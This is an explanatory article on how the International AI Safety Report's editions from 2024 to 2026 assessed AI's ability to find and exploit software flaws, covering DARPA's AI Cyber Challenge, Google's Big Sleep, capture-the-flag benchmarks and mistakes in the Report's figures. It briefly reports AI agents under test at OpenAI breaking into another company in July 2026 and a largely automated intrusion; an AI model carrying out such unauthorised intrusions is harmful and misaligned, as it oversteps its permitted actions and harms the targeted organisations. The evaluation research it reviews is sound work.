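# AI and Cyberattacks in the International AI Safety Report, 2024 to 2026

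## The Report, its editions and the terms it uses

The International AI Safety Report is a series of publications that review the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, the risks it brings, and the methods that might reduce them. The series covers only general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many kinds of task, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, chairs it. Governments back the work but do not write it. Five publications appeared between May 2024 and February 2026, and four of them assess how far AI systems can find weaknesses in software and use them to break into computers.

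### Where the Report came from and who writes it

The series goes back to the AI Safety Summit, which the UK held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. By the summit's second day, the countries present had agreed to support an independent "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, and the UK had commissioned Bengio to chair it. Under the terms in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the writers would summarise existing research, produce no new material and make no policy or regulatory recommendations.

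Three months later the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out who does what. The Chair appoints the Writing Group, the independent researchers who draft the text, and has the final say on scope and wording. The Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by governments and a few international bodies, meets at least twice per report and comments on drafts. The Chair seeks agreement among the Panel and decides if there is none. A member who still objects to the near-final text can have their view noted in a footnote or appendix. The writers are also asked to say where experts agree and disagree, and they may use sources that haven't been peer reviewed because the field moves so fast.

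No government signs off the Report's wording, whereas governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summaries for policymakers line by line. Bengio has said it was important to him that the UK agreed to give the scientists complete independence, and the editions carry a disclaimer separating their contents from the views of the supporting governments. The Report's judgements on AI and hacking are therefore those of a group of researchers, made after nominees of some thirty governments had the chance to object, and are not the positions of those governments.

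The Report is barred from making recommendations, so it contains evidence relevant to whether a state should restrict access to models with strong hacking ability, but no answer to that question.

### The five publications

The Interim Report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), presented the first results in May 2024. Seventy-five experts produced it, and the UK government meant it to inform discussions at the AI Seoul Summit that month. A second, fuller version was originally due in the last quarter of 2024.

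That version, the 2025 Report, came out slightly late, on 29 January 2025, ahead of the AI Action Summit in Paris. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) had 96 contributors. Writing ended on 5 December 2024, so the main text does not cover later events. At publication, the UK government (2025) promised to keep providing the secretariat, the series' administrative staff, until the participating countries agreed on a long-term home for it.

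Bengio then concluded that one edition a year was too slow because, he wrote, important changes in AI can happen within months and sometimes weeks. The team therefore began to issue Key Updates, shorter papers between the full editions. The First Key Update, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, dates from October 2025 and covers advances in capabilities and their implications for several risks, including cyberattacks. Some of its figures run to August 2025. In AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio described the update as a bridge to the next full edition.

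The *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) followed in November 2025 and turned from the risks to ways to manage them: training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring their use, and the safety frameworks that companies write for themselves. It treats hacking as a side issue, noting for instance that a developer cannot easily remove a model's ability to attack computers while keeping the coding skill that customers pay for.

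The 2026 Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is the second full edition. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reproduces its press release, dated 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India. Over 100 experts contributed. The writers narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped topics such as bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage but kept cyberattacks. The Bletchley Declaration, which countries issued at the 2023 summit, had already named cybersecurity as one of the risks of frontier models.

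The list of people who comment on drafts also changed. In July 2025 the United States still had a nominee on the Panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, but it does not appear in the 2026 edition's list. The companies that reviewed drafts of both full editions include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and OpenAI joined them for the second. These firms build many of the models whose hacking ability the Report assesses. The writers decide which of the firms' comments to accept.

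| Publication | Date | Passage on cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Report | May 2024 | "Cyber offence", pp. 44–45 |
| 2025 Report | 29 January 2025 | "Cyber offence", pp. 72–78 |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | A passage among the risks it reviews |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | No section of its own |
| 2026 Report | 3 February 2026 | "Cyberattacks", pp. 57–63 |

Coverage of AI and cyberattacks grew from under two pages in the first publication to seven in the second. It also fills seven pages of the 2026 Report, which is much shorter than the 2025 Report. The references begin on page 157 in the 2026 Report and on page 230 in the 2025 Report. Page counts are a crude measure of attention, but they show that almost all the detail is in the two full editions.

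No further Key Update appears to have come out since February 2026. The Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025), a page last revised on 1 June 2026, still describes that paper as the second of two. Bengio also co-chairs a United Nations scientific panel on AI, which issued a preliminary report for a meeting in Geneva in July 2026, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. That panel is a separate body, and its report is not part of this series.

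### The Chair's note on o3

Writing on the 2025 Report ended on 5 December 2024. In the weeks before publication, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shared early test results for a new model called o3. It was too late to rework the text, so Bengio added a note of his own at the front, before the key findings.

By his account, o3 did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. On some tests it beat many human experts, though not all. On one test of abstract reasoning it reached a level that many experts, including him, had thought out of reach until recently. He thought progress might stay fast or even accelerate. A good part of the gain seemed to him to come from letting a model use more computing power on each problem, which the Report calls inference scaling. That made models more expensive to run, but the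 Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model, R1, which suggested to him that researchers were bringing the cost down.

The tests in the note's chart include FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software), none of which requires a model to attack anything. Bengio inferred the possible cyber risk from earlier advances in science and programming, which had come with more evidence of risks such as cyber and biological attacks, and added that the same abilities could help defenders. He wrote that nobody outside the company yet knew how o3 performed on open-ended work in the real world, and that he had no information that would confirm or rule out major new risks. He advised people to read the risk assessments "with the understanding that AI has gained capabilities since the report was written".

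That advice matters for the cyber section, whose conclusions describe the systems of early December 2024. The First Key Update, by Bengio and colleagues, reports that the best models could solve about 40% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of software repairs, in late 2024 and over 60% by the middle of 2025. The length of software task that leading systems could complete half the time rose from 18 minutes to over two hours in about a year. Some of the gain on SWE-bench Verified may not be real, since the update also cites signs that models had memorised benchmark problems during training. Neither figure measures attacks, but finding and repairing a fault in a program takes much of the skill that an attacker needs, so a reader in October 2025 had good reason to doubt that the January conclusions still held.

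### From a flaw to an intrusion

The cyber passages use a few security terms, which one invented example can explain. Suppose a clinic has a website where patients book appointments and upload insurance forms.

An attacker first looks up which of the clinic's machines anyone can reach from the internet and works out that the site runs a certain version of a booking package. She gets a copy of the package, studies it, and notices that the upload page checks each file's name but not its contents. A visitor could therefore put a program on the server instead of the form the clinic expects. This mistake is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or hardware that someone can use to break its security. She has harmed nobody so far, and an honest researcher could have found the same flaw.

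Next she prepares and uploads a file that passes the name check and lets her run commands on the server. The file is an *exploit*, which is any code or input that uses a vulnerability.

She now controls one web server, but her account on it has few rights and the patient records are on another machine. She searches the server until she finds a password that an administrator left in a settings file, logs in to the records machine with it, copies the database in small portions to avoid triggering the monitoring software, and sends the copy out. The whole sequence, from the survey to the theft, is called an *attack chain*. Software flaws matter at only some of its steps. She could have skipped the upload page and tricked a receptionist into giving her a password, and many real attackers do something similar.

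When she finds the flaw, the company that makes the booking package doesn't know about it. Such a flaw is called a *zero-day*, because its maker has had no days to fix it. If somebody reports it, the company writes a *patch*, a corrected piece of code, and normally publishes a notice describing the problem. Clinics that install the patch are safe from this exploit, but the notice makes the others easier to attack, because any attacker can read it and learn where to look.

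Security trainers have long turned parts of a cyberattack into a game called *capture the flag* (CTF). The organisers build a small system with a weakness in it and hide a short text, the flag, where only a successful intruder can read it. Handing in the text proves the break-in, so no judge has to examine how the player did it. This makes the game useful for testing AI models, because a program can mark thousands of attempts. The game is simpler than a real attack because the player knows that a weakness exists and that a solution is possible, and usually nobody is trying to throw her off the system.

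### Three abilities

The clinic's attacker used at least three abilities, and a person or a model can have one of them without the others, so there may be no single answer to whether AI can carry out cyberattacks.

Finding a flaw means reading or probing software until a real weakness turns up. The most common failure is a false alarm. If a tool flags a thousand suspicious lines and only three are real flaws, a person still has to do nearly all the work. Good evidence of this ability would be finding flaws in widely used software that the software's maintainers have confirmed.

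Exploiting a flaw means producing something that works against a running system. This can be harder than finding it, because systems have defences of their own. If the clinic's server had refused to run anything from its upload folder, the flaw would still have existed but would have been useless on its own. Exploiting a flaw can also be easier than finding it, since an attacker may start from somebody else's discovery and read the details in the maker's notice. The evidence of success is fairly clear-cut, because the exploit either gives the attacker control or it doesn't.

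Completing a whole intrusion requires many steps in the right order, over hours or weeks, on a network that nobody has described in advance. Small error rates compound across these steps. If a system has a 90% chance of getting each of ten steps right, independently of the others, it completes the whole chain in about 35% of its attempts (0.9¹⁰). At 80% per step, it completes the chain in about 11%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real steps are not independent and an attacker can often try again after a failure, at the risk of being noticed. Compounding errors are why a model could do very well on single CTF tasks and still fail at a full attack.

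The calculation also assumes that the system works alone. A criminal who knows how to move through a network but cannot write exploits needs help only with the exploits, so a model that cannot complete the whole attack chain may still be good enough.

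## Finding vulnerabilities

The Interim Report listed finding vulnerabilities among the labour-intensive tasks that attackers face, and reasoned that AI could help them by automating parts of that work. It did not separately assess whether AI can find flaws in software. It said that the models of May 2024 could hack a highly insecure website, and that better planning might later allow AI to find and exploit flaws at scale. Its only claim about the current use of AI to find flaws was that defenders could already use it to find and fix them in less time. It saw "no substantial evidence yet" that AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks in a way that would favour attackers.

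The January 2025 Report says that AI's ability to discover vulnerabilities had "increased significantly" since the Interim Report. It also says that AI can help an attacker find flaws in source code only "to some extent", and that traditional methods "remain dominant for now". The 2026 Report drops that qualification. It describes AI systems as "particularly good at discovering software vulnerabilities" and identifies discovery as an area with particularly strong evidence that AI gives meaningful help.

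The two editions do not necessarily conflict, because they compare different things. The 2025 Report compares AI with other ways of finding flaws. The 2026 Report compares finding flaws with the other things AI does in an attack, such as breaking encryption, which it says AI does poorly. AI could be better at finding flaws than at anything else in hacking and still do worse than the older tools. The 2026 Report does not revisit whether the older tools still dominate, so the answer has to come from the evidence.

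### How a model searches source code

Before language models, security researchers had three main ways of finding flaws: reading the code themselves, running a static analyser, or running a fuzzer. A static analyser checks code against patterns of known mistakes without running it, and tends to raise many false alarms. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and records any that make it crash. Fuzzers raise few false alarms because a crash is strong evidence of a flaw, but they can get stuck when a program requires input in a precise format before it runs the part with the flaw.

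A language model can read code somewhat as a person does, inferring what a function is meant to do, noticing that a check is missing, and working out what input would reach that spot. *AI Cyber Risk Benchmark* (Ristea, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2024) gives an example from a version of the web server Nginx in which competition organisers had inserted flaws. One flaw was in the handling of TRACE, a rarely used type of web request. A TRACE request with an overlong custom header made the server write past the end of a block of memory. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote such a request and triggered the flaw. The older GPT-4o also wrote a request with a long enough header, but made it an ordinary GET request, so the faulty code never ran.

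Neither model had to be trusted, because a debugging tool called a sanitizer monitored the server and reported illegal uses of memory. An attempt counted as a success if the sanitizer produced the right report. Otherwise, the model received the output, criticised its previous attempt and tried again, up to eight times. Most of the systems in this section use some version of this loop, in which a model makes a guess, an automated tool checks it, and the model uses the result to make its next guess.

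The loop works well when the searcher has the source code, which is why finding flaws in code is easier than breaking into an unknown system. The searcher can see which conditions lead to the faulty line, and it can run a private copy thousands of times with debuggers attached without anyone noticing the failures. The attacker in the clinic example gained this advantage when she got her own copy of the booking package. Without that copy, she would have had only the live site's replies to go on.

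According to the 2025 Report, hacking into live systems had resisted automation because a single wrong character can ruin an attempt and the target gives little indication of what went wrong. The 2026 Report warns that results from tests on source code do not reliably carry over to settings where the attacker cannot see the code. This limits what those tests show, but a good deal of important software is open source, so attackers can read its code.

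### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest test of AI's ability to find vulnerabilities was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025 with the health research agency ARPA-H. Entrants built "cyber reasoning systems", programs that must find and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA's similar Cyber Grand Challenge, held from 2014 to 2016, used simplified programs on a contrived computer architecture, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes the system that won the AI Cyber Challenge. The later contest used real open-source software and gave entrants access to language models.

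In the August 2024 semifinal, DARPA (2024) ran nearly 40 systems on modified versions of five projects: Jenkins, the Linux kernel, Nginx, SQLite3 and Apache Tika. Its experts had planted flaws, called synthetic vulnerabilities, in the code so that the organisers could score the search. Together the systems found 22 planted flaws and repaired 15. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the programme manager, Carney, puts the number of planted flaws at 59, so the systems missed nearly two thirds. They also found one real bug in SQLite3, a database engine.

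This was the main competition evidence behind the 2025 verdict, and "to some extent" describes it fairly. The same edition's key findings use looser wording, stating that AI systems had found and exploited vulnerabilities "in real open source software projects". The projects were real, but organisers had planted all the flaws except the one SQLite bug. To prove a flaw, a system had to supply an input that made the program misbehave, typically by crashing it. The competition did not require the further step of turning a crash into control of a machine.

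Seven teams advanced to the final, and Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) later examined their code, logs and scores in *SoK*. The systems ran without human help for about 143 hours, each with up to $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The scored part had 48 challenges from 24 projects, including the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. To keep models from recalling answers from their training data, the organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, using older, publicly known ones as inspiration.

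The final's official totals come in two versions, because DARPA later lowered its count of planted flaws from 70 to 63.

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, as first announced | Final, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 70 | 63 |
| Found by all systems together | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Repaired by all systems together | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 | 18 |

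The rise from 37% to 86% does not measure how much AI improved in a year. The challenges were different, the teams had a year to improve their systems, and, according to DARPA, the credit for language models rose from $5,000 to $50,000 per team. The final's format also narrowed the search. Of the 63 flaws, 30 were in a recent code change of 163 to 1,407 lines that the system was told to examine. The other 33 could be anywhere in a project. Every scored challenge also came with harnesses, small programs that pass an input to one part of the software, so the systems did not have to work out where to start. Someone searching an unfamiliar program may have to build harnesses first.

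Technical failures also suggest that the totals understate what the methods could do. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams' scores to crashes and bugs in the teams' systems. One Wireshark challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably knocked out two previously competitive teams. Another team, Lacrosse, had a master scheduler that ran out of memory and permanently stopped its system. Even the winner, Team Atlanta, failed without noticing on every challenge from the Java project poi, which held seven of the 63 planted flaws.

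#### How much of it was AI?

All seven finalists ran fuzzers, and most used language models to improve them. A model would read the harness, work out what input the program expected, and write a short Python script to generate good starting inputs. When the fuzzer got stuck at a check in the program, the model could write an input to get past it. Five teams also had models pick out suspicious code and write inputs themselves to trigger the suspected bugs. These teams passed the models' failed attempts to the fuzzers, hoping that small random changes would make some of them work.

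Relying more on language models did not clearly lead to higher scores. Team 42-b3yond-6ug built its system around fuzzing and program analysis, with language models only in supporting roles, and earned the second-highest score for finding flaws, 70.1 points against Team Atlanta's 79.6. Trail of Bits came second overall with a system that avoids the most advanced reasoning models and uses language models only where older tools fall short. Carney's spending figures suggest the same, since language models accounted for $82,000 of the roughly $359,000 the teams spent in total.

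The final is strong evidence that language models and conventional tools together find many flaws, but much weaker evidence that models have overtaken the older tools. DARPA's totals do not separate the flaws that models found from those that fuzzing would have found anyway. The 2026 Report mentions that the competitors' AI had "access to conventional security tools", but not in its key findings, so people who read only those may think a model found the flaws alone.

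Most finalists also raised few false alarms, with over 80% of their proofs of flaws and over 75% of their repairs valid. Theori and the team All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain did much worse on repairs, at 31.7% and 23.3%, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on a few challenges. Theori lost second place because of the resulting penalty. Repairs are harder to check automatically than proofs, because a proof can be confirmed mostly by the crash it causes, while a system has to show that a repair removes the flaw and that the program still works.

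### Who found 77% of the flaws?

The First Key Update reports that "one AI system" in the DARPA challenge identified 77% of the synthetic vulnerabilities and patched 61%, across 54 million lines of code. The 2026 Report also attributes the 77% figure to a single AI system and lists it among the key findings of its cyber section.

This is a mistake, because the figures are combined results for all seven systems. Carney's slides list both percentages under the competition's aggregate results, with 54 of 70 flaws found and 43 of 70 repaired. DARPA's announcement, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), also gives the 54 and the 43 as totals for the competitors' systems. No source gives either figure for a single finalist.

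They are also out of date. An editor's note on the announcement explains the correction from 70 flaws to 63, which raises the figures to 86% and 68%. The note is undated, so it may have been added after the 2026 Report was finished. DARPA's text also wrongly describes the 68% as a share of the vulnerabilities identified. The 43 flaws are 68% of all 63 planted flaws and about 80% of the 54 that the systems found.

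The scores give a rough minimum for how many flaws the best single system, Team Atlanta's, found and repaired. A proof of a flaw earned between one and two points, depending on how quickly it arrived, so the team's 79.6 points for proofs required at least 40 accepted proofs. Repairs earned three to six points each, so its 171 points for repairs required at least 29 accepted repairs. If all of these concerned planted flaws, Team Atlanta found at least 63% of the planted flaws and repaired at least 46%. Some may have concerned real flaws, which would lower both shares. Even so, the winner found and repaired a large share of the flaws, so the Reports' claim is overstated but not baseless.

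The 2026 key finding also wrongly states that the AI agent's 77% placed it in the top 5% of over 400 mostly human teams. DARPA's competition had 42 entrants and seven finalists, all automated, so this ranking must come from somewhere else. It probably comes from AI vs. Humans, a capture-the-flag event in which AI teams played against human ones, which the AI safety organisation Palisade Research describes in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025). The key finding seems to combine results from two competitions that tested different skills, and to credit both to one agent that took part in neither as described.

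It matters whether the figure is for one system or for all seven combined. The combined figure is useful to a defender, who can run all seven systems because DARPA required the finalists to publish their code. An official who wants to know how capable a typical AI system had become needs the figure for one system, but the Reports gave the combined figure.

### Flaws that nobody planted

AI systems have now found several flaws that had survived years of inspection in widely used software. Unlike planted flaws, these were not designed to be findable.

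The finalists in DARPA's competition found 18 real vulnerabilities, six in C projects and 12 in Java projects, which the organisers reported to the maintainers. Maintainers had already independently found and fixed one of the C flaws. The teams also produced 11 repairs, all for Java. The semifinal had yielded only one real bug, in a year when the same kind of system had far smaller budgets. The increase is notable even though the final covered many more projects.

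Google's Big Sleep is an AI agent that looks for flaws in real software. Both full editions of the Report cite vulnerabilities it found in SQLite. The 2025 Report describes a previously unknown, exploitable vulnerability whose discovery led to a fix before anyone used it in an attack. The 2026 Report cites a later find, a critical memory corruption flaw of a kind that can let an attacker take control of a computer.

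Big Sleep grew out of an earlier Google effort, Project Naptime, which Ristea and colleagues summarise. Naptime gave a language model the tools of a human researcher, including a code browser, a debugger and a Python interpreter. With these, models did much better on an existing security test than earlier results had suggested, though they still struggled with real research. One of Naptime's uses was variant analysis, which means searching for mistakes similar to an already fixed flaw. This is more promising than an open-ended search because the earlier flaw shows what to look for.

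SQLite's developers test it heavily, and fuzzers have run against it for years. Big Sleep's discovery shows that AI can find serious flaws in well-tested code, and suggests that a model can notice things fuzzers miss. This supports the 2026 verdict more directly than any benchmark score. However, Google chose what to announce, and the 2025 Report marks the source with an asterisk, its sign for a publication by an AI company. The successes Google announced do not show how many projects the agent searched without result, how many false leads people had to discard, or how much expert time each find took.

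### The chart of o1's scores

The 2025 Report uses a chart to show progress in finding vulnerabilities. According to its caption, OpenAI's "new o1 model" autonomously detected 79% of vulnerabilities on the AI Cyber Challenge, against 21% for GPT-4o. The other lines on the chart come from capture-the-flag tests. The 79% and 21% come from Ristea and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI. The percentages are sound, but the Report describes them inaccurately.

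Ristea and colleagues tested six models on the semifinal's Nginx project, which DARPA had published after the event. The best model triggered 11 of 14 flaws and GPT-4o triggered three, which gives the 79% and 21% in the Report's chart. The paper's percentages are lower, 64.71% and 17.65%, because it divides by 17. The flaws are numbered up to 17, but three of those numbers have no corresponding flaw in the project, so 14 is the right denominator.

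The best model, however, was o1-preview, an early version of o1 that OpenAI released in September 2024. The full o1 came out that December. The test was also separate from the competition. The researchers ran it themselves on one of the five projects after the semifinal.

The most important difference is that the models "detected" flaws without having to do most of the search. The researchers gave each model the files that contained the flaw, the code of the harness, and the exact error that the sanitizer should report. They also repaired all the other flaws first so that these wouldn't distract the model. The model then had to spot the mistake in a few files known to contain it and write an input that triggered it, which still takes skill, as the TRACE example shows.

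The detailed results also complicate the picture of general progress, because five of the six models solved only two or three flaws each. These included o1-mini, which OpenAI released on the same day as o1-preview, and an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did slightly worse than the June version. The Report's chart shows only the best new model of each month, so it leaves out o1-mini's score. The steep rise on the chart reflects one model that was far ahead of its contemporaries.

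That model solved five flaws at the first attempt and all four that the organisers had rated hard, but failed one they had rated easy. The whole run cost $31. On one of its three failures, the model sometimes refused to help, perhaps because its notes on earlier attempts made the request look suspicious, so the score may slightly understate its ability.

### HonestCyberEval and CyberGym

The Turing Institute's test, later named HonestCyberEval, is one of four benchmarks that the 2026 Report plots to show progress in AI's cyber skills. The conclusion of Ristea and colleagues' paper, apparently revised after the rest, gives o1-preview, a model from September 2024, a score of 92.85%, or 13 of 14 flaws. It adds that the full o1 from December 2024 did worse and that newer models such as o3-mini had moderate success. Each flaw is worth about seven percentage points, so the order of the models should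 not count for much. Because o1-preview missed only one flaw, the test can hardly measure progress in 2025, the year in which the Report's verdict changed.

The benchmark also makes finding vulnerabilities easier than it is in practice. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), which compares several security tests, notes that HonestCyberEval points the model to the code with the flaw, which no real attacker can count on. A model that fails the test would very probably fail in practice too, but a success is only weak evidence that the same model would have found the flaw in a project of several hundred thousand lines.

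CyberGym contains over 1,500 real vulnerabilities from major software projects, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), roughly a hundred times as many as HonestCyberEval. The larger number makes small improvements measurable and a lucky result less likely. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* rates CyberGym more realistic and more rigorous, and also the most expensive of the tests it compares.

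The 2026 Report plots CyberGym scores too, though its text quotes none of them. The caption describes the task as generating inputs that trigger *known* vulnerabilities in real software. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* goes further, describing CyberGym as a realistic test of end-to-end discovery and exploitation. If the Report's caption is right, a high score shows that a model can reproduce flaws that others have already found. That ability is useful to an attacker working from a software maker's notice, but it is only indirect evidence that the model could have found the flaws on its own.

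The 2026 Report claims that AI is particularly good at discovering flaws, but neither benchmark measures that ability. The claim rests mainly on DARPA's final and on Big Sleep's finds in SQLite. Both support it, but DARPA's final tested seven systems that combined models with fuzzers, and the company behind Big Sleep chose which successes to report. The error over the 77% matters more than an ordinary slip because the 77% is the only number in the Report's key findings for how good AI has become at finding flaws.

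## Exploiting vulnerabilities and completing an attack

Finding a flaw is only the first of the three abilities that the clinic's attacker used. The Reports also assessed whether AI could exploit flaws and whether it could complete an attack without a person's help. From May 2024 to February 2026 they gave roughly the same answer: AI could do a growing share of the work, but not all of it. The evidence supported that answer until July 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into another company.

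### The verdict from 2024 to 2026

The Interim Report acknowledged that models could do narrow tasks on their own, but judged that existing ones could not carry out multi-step attacks that need longer planning, despite consistent research efforts. In one of its diagrams, a novice hacker gives a model some security textbooks and a website to attack, and the model finds a working attack by trial and error and returns the details. The novice still has to choose the target and do whatever comes next.

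The 2025 Report said that general-purpose AI had shown "low to moderate success in automating system and network hacking", but that no published system had yet broken into a real network on its own. Criminal groups and intelligence agencies have little reason to publish what they build, so one of them could have had such a system even though researchers had not demonstrated one.

In October 2025, the First Key Update reported that AI systems were competing with top human teams in hacking competitions. That sentence also covers finding and patching flaws, and its six sources are mixed. They include a 2021 survey, which predates the current generation of language models, and the UK AI Safety Institute's test results from May 2024. The update still found "significant weaknesses" in AI systems' ability to carry out full attack sequences without human guidance, and it concluded that people working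 with AI were the main near-term threat.

The Second Key Update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), discusses autonomy from the developers' side and reaches no conclusion about autonomous attacks. It notes that agents become harder to oversee as they act faster and in more complex settings. Some developers now make an agent ask its user to confirm a plan before it acts. This protects users from the agent's mistakes but does not stop a user who wants the attack to go ahead.

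The 2026 Report states in its key findings that AI systems are automating more parts of cyberattacks "but cannot yet execute them autonomously". It adds that nobody has reported an attack that was autonomous from start to finish. The nearest case was an intrusion that an AI company described as 80–90% automated, in which people still made the critical decisions.

The body of the 2026 Report is more careful than its key findings. The reason it gives is that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences". A system that completes an attack once in ten attempts is unreliable, but an attacker with time to spare may need only one success. The key finding leaves out "reliably" and was false five months later, when the claim with that word included might still have been true.

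### Why a whole attack is harder than its parts

The 2025 Report attributed the difficulty to working against live targets, where an attacker can see little of the system and a single wrong character can ruin an attempt. The attacker has to find out which machines exist and what they run, guess how to get in, test the guess, and change plan when it fails.

The clinic attacker from the first section shows why feedback matters. If she gets one character wrong in the file she uploads, the server returns a general error message or nothing at all. She can't tell whether the clinic has already installed the patch, she has misjudged the flaw, or she has made a typing mistake. An experienced person would probably check for the mistake before giving up. A model has to make the same judgement on the same poor evidence, and again at every later step.

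According to the 2026 Report, AI agents attempting attacks issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what the Report calls operational state, and failed to recover from simple errors unless a person stepped in. Operational state is everything an attacker has to remember during the operation, such as which machine they are on, which passwords work where, and what they have already tried. An agent that loses this information may try a valid password on the wrong machine or map the same network twice.

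Failing to recover from errors probably hurts performance most, as a variation on the earlier calculation illustrates. A system that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time completes the chain in about 35% of attempts. If it notices every failure and can retry once at the same odds, its success rate per step rises to 99%, and it completes the chain in about 90% of attempts. With 80% per step, one retry raises the completion rate from 11% to about 66%. These numbers are as artificial as before, and on a real network each retry gives defenders another chance to notice the attack. Still, a model could become much better at completing whole attacks by recovering from errors, even if its odds on each try stayed the same.

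This weakness extends beyond hacking. In the executive summary, Bengio and colleagues list recovering from basic errors in longer workflows among the tasks that leading AI systems generally do poorly. If so, developers who train models to finish long programming jobs are also removing an obstacle to autonomous attacks, whether or not they intend to.

The evidence for these failures was already ageing when the 2026 Report came out in February. The Report cites four sources for them. The oldest is the 2023 paper on PentestGPT, a tool that uses language models for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. That paper is older than the Interim Report. The other three date from 2025, and the models they cover can be no newer than about the middle of that year, so even the newest were more than half a year old when the Report was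 published. The Report cites one of the three, *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Autonomously Execute Multi-Host Network Attacks* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), both to show that AI systems can independently probe laboratory networks for weaknesses and to show that they fail at long attacks. Both can be true.

### The tests of 2024

The 2025 Report based the phrase "low to moderate success" largely on capture-the-flag exercises. Those results are now out of date because the companies have since replaced the tested models several times.

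Cybench, a 2024 benchmark, consists of professional-level capture-the-flag tasks. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, scored 10% on it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, scored 17.5%. The 2025 Report's chart presents these scores as rates of detecting vulnerabilities. This slightly understates the models' abilities, since a player normally has to exploit a vulnerability, not just find it, to reach the flag. Without guidance, no model solved a task that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes.

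The companies' own tests gave similar results. On OpenAI's internal high-school-level CTF tasks, GPT-4o scored 20% and o1 scored 43%, but OpenAI still classed o1 as low-risk for hacking. Google reported that Gemini 1.5 did no better than its predecessors on Google's CTF tests and had improved only at simple offensive tasks. Models could complete easy and medium tasks when researchers gave them better tools or added software that made them reason step by step. Teams of agents could find previously unknown flaws, though not very complicated ones.

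These scores were probably too low even for the models of the time. GPT-4o originally scored up to 40% on InterCode-CTF, another popular test. According to *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, other researchers then spent five weeks improving the supporting software and raised the same model's score to 92%. OpenAI and Google knew their own models well, so their tests may have come closer to the models' real ability. But since better software alone raised a score that much, a low score from 2024 shows only the minimum a model could do.

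### Eleven minutes, 35 minutes and an hour

The 2025 Report gives two comparisons between models and people that seem to conflict. Models failed at anything that took the best human teams more than 11 minutes, yet several set-ups performed about as well as people who had around 35 minutes per task. These set-ups included Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its own and pairs in which one model advised another, such as o1-mini advising GPT-4o.

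The two figures come from different studies and measure different things. The 11 minutes is how long the best human team took. An ordinary player might need hours for the same task, so an 11-minute limit on this scale is less of a weakness than it sounds. The 35 minutes is how long people were given to solve as much as they could. The Report doesn't describe those people or their tasks, so it is hard to know how impressive it was to match them.

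Palisade Research used a third measure in March 2025. The organisers of Cyber Apocalypse, an annual competition, recorded how long the median participant took from first opening a task to submitting the flag. From these times, Palisade estimated that AI agents could solve tasks of about one hour half the time. The estimate depends on which human teams count as experts, but it stayed within the same order of magnitude when Palisade repeated the calculation with different groups.

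The figures of 11 minutes in 2024 and an hour in 2025 aren't directly comparable, because the tasks and people differed, and one figure marks the hardest task a model solved while the other marks the task length at which agents succeed half the time. The 2025 Report listed the lack of human baselines among the main gaps in the evidence. It also noted that success rates ignore near misses, in which a model almost succeeds and a person with moderate experience could finish the job. Counting near misses as failures makes sense for measuring whether AI can attack alone, but it understates what a person with a model can do.

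### Where the top-5% claim comes from

The 2026 Report's key findings wrongly link the 77% from DARPA's competition to a top-5% placing among over 400 teams, for which they cite no source. The placing matches the result of AI vs. Humans, a contest that Palisade and the training company Hack The Box held on 14–16 March 2025, where the best AI agent, CAI, came 20th of 403 registered teams. The Palisade paper is also in the 2026 Report's reference list, so it is very likely the source.

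CAI's 20th place among 403 registered teams is just inside the top 5%, but only 158 of those teams solved any task. Among those 158, CAI was in the top 13%, as *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* also reports. The 13% figure is the better guide to how AI compared with people who took part, because teams that solved nothing may not have tried. The 20th place isn't quite settled either. *CAI* (2025), a paper by CAI's makers, also claims a place in the top 20, but their later paper, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), ranks it 21st, which is just outside the top 5%.

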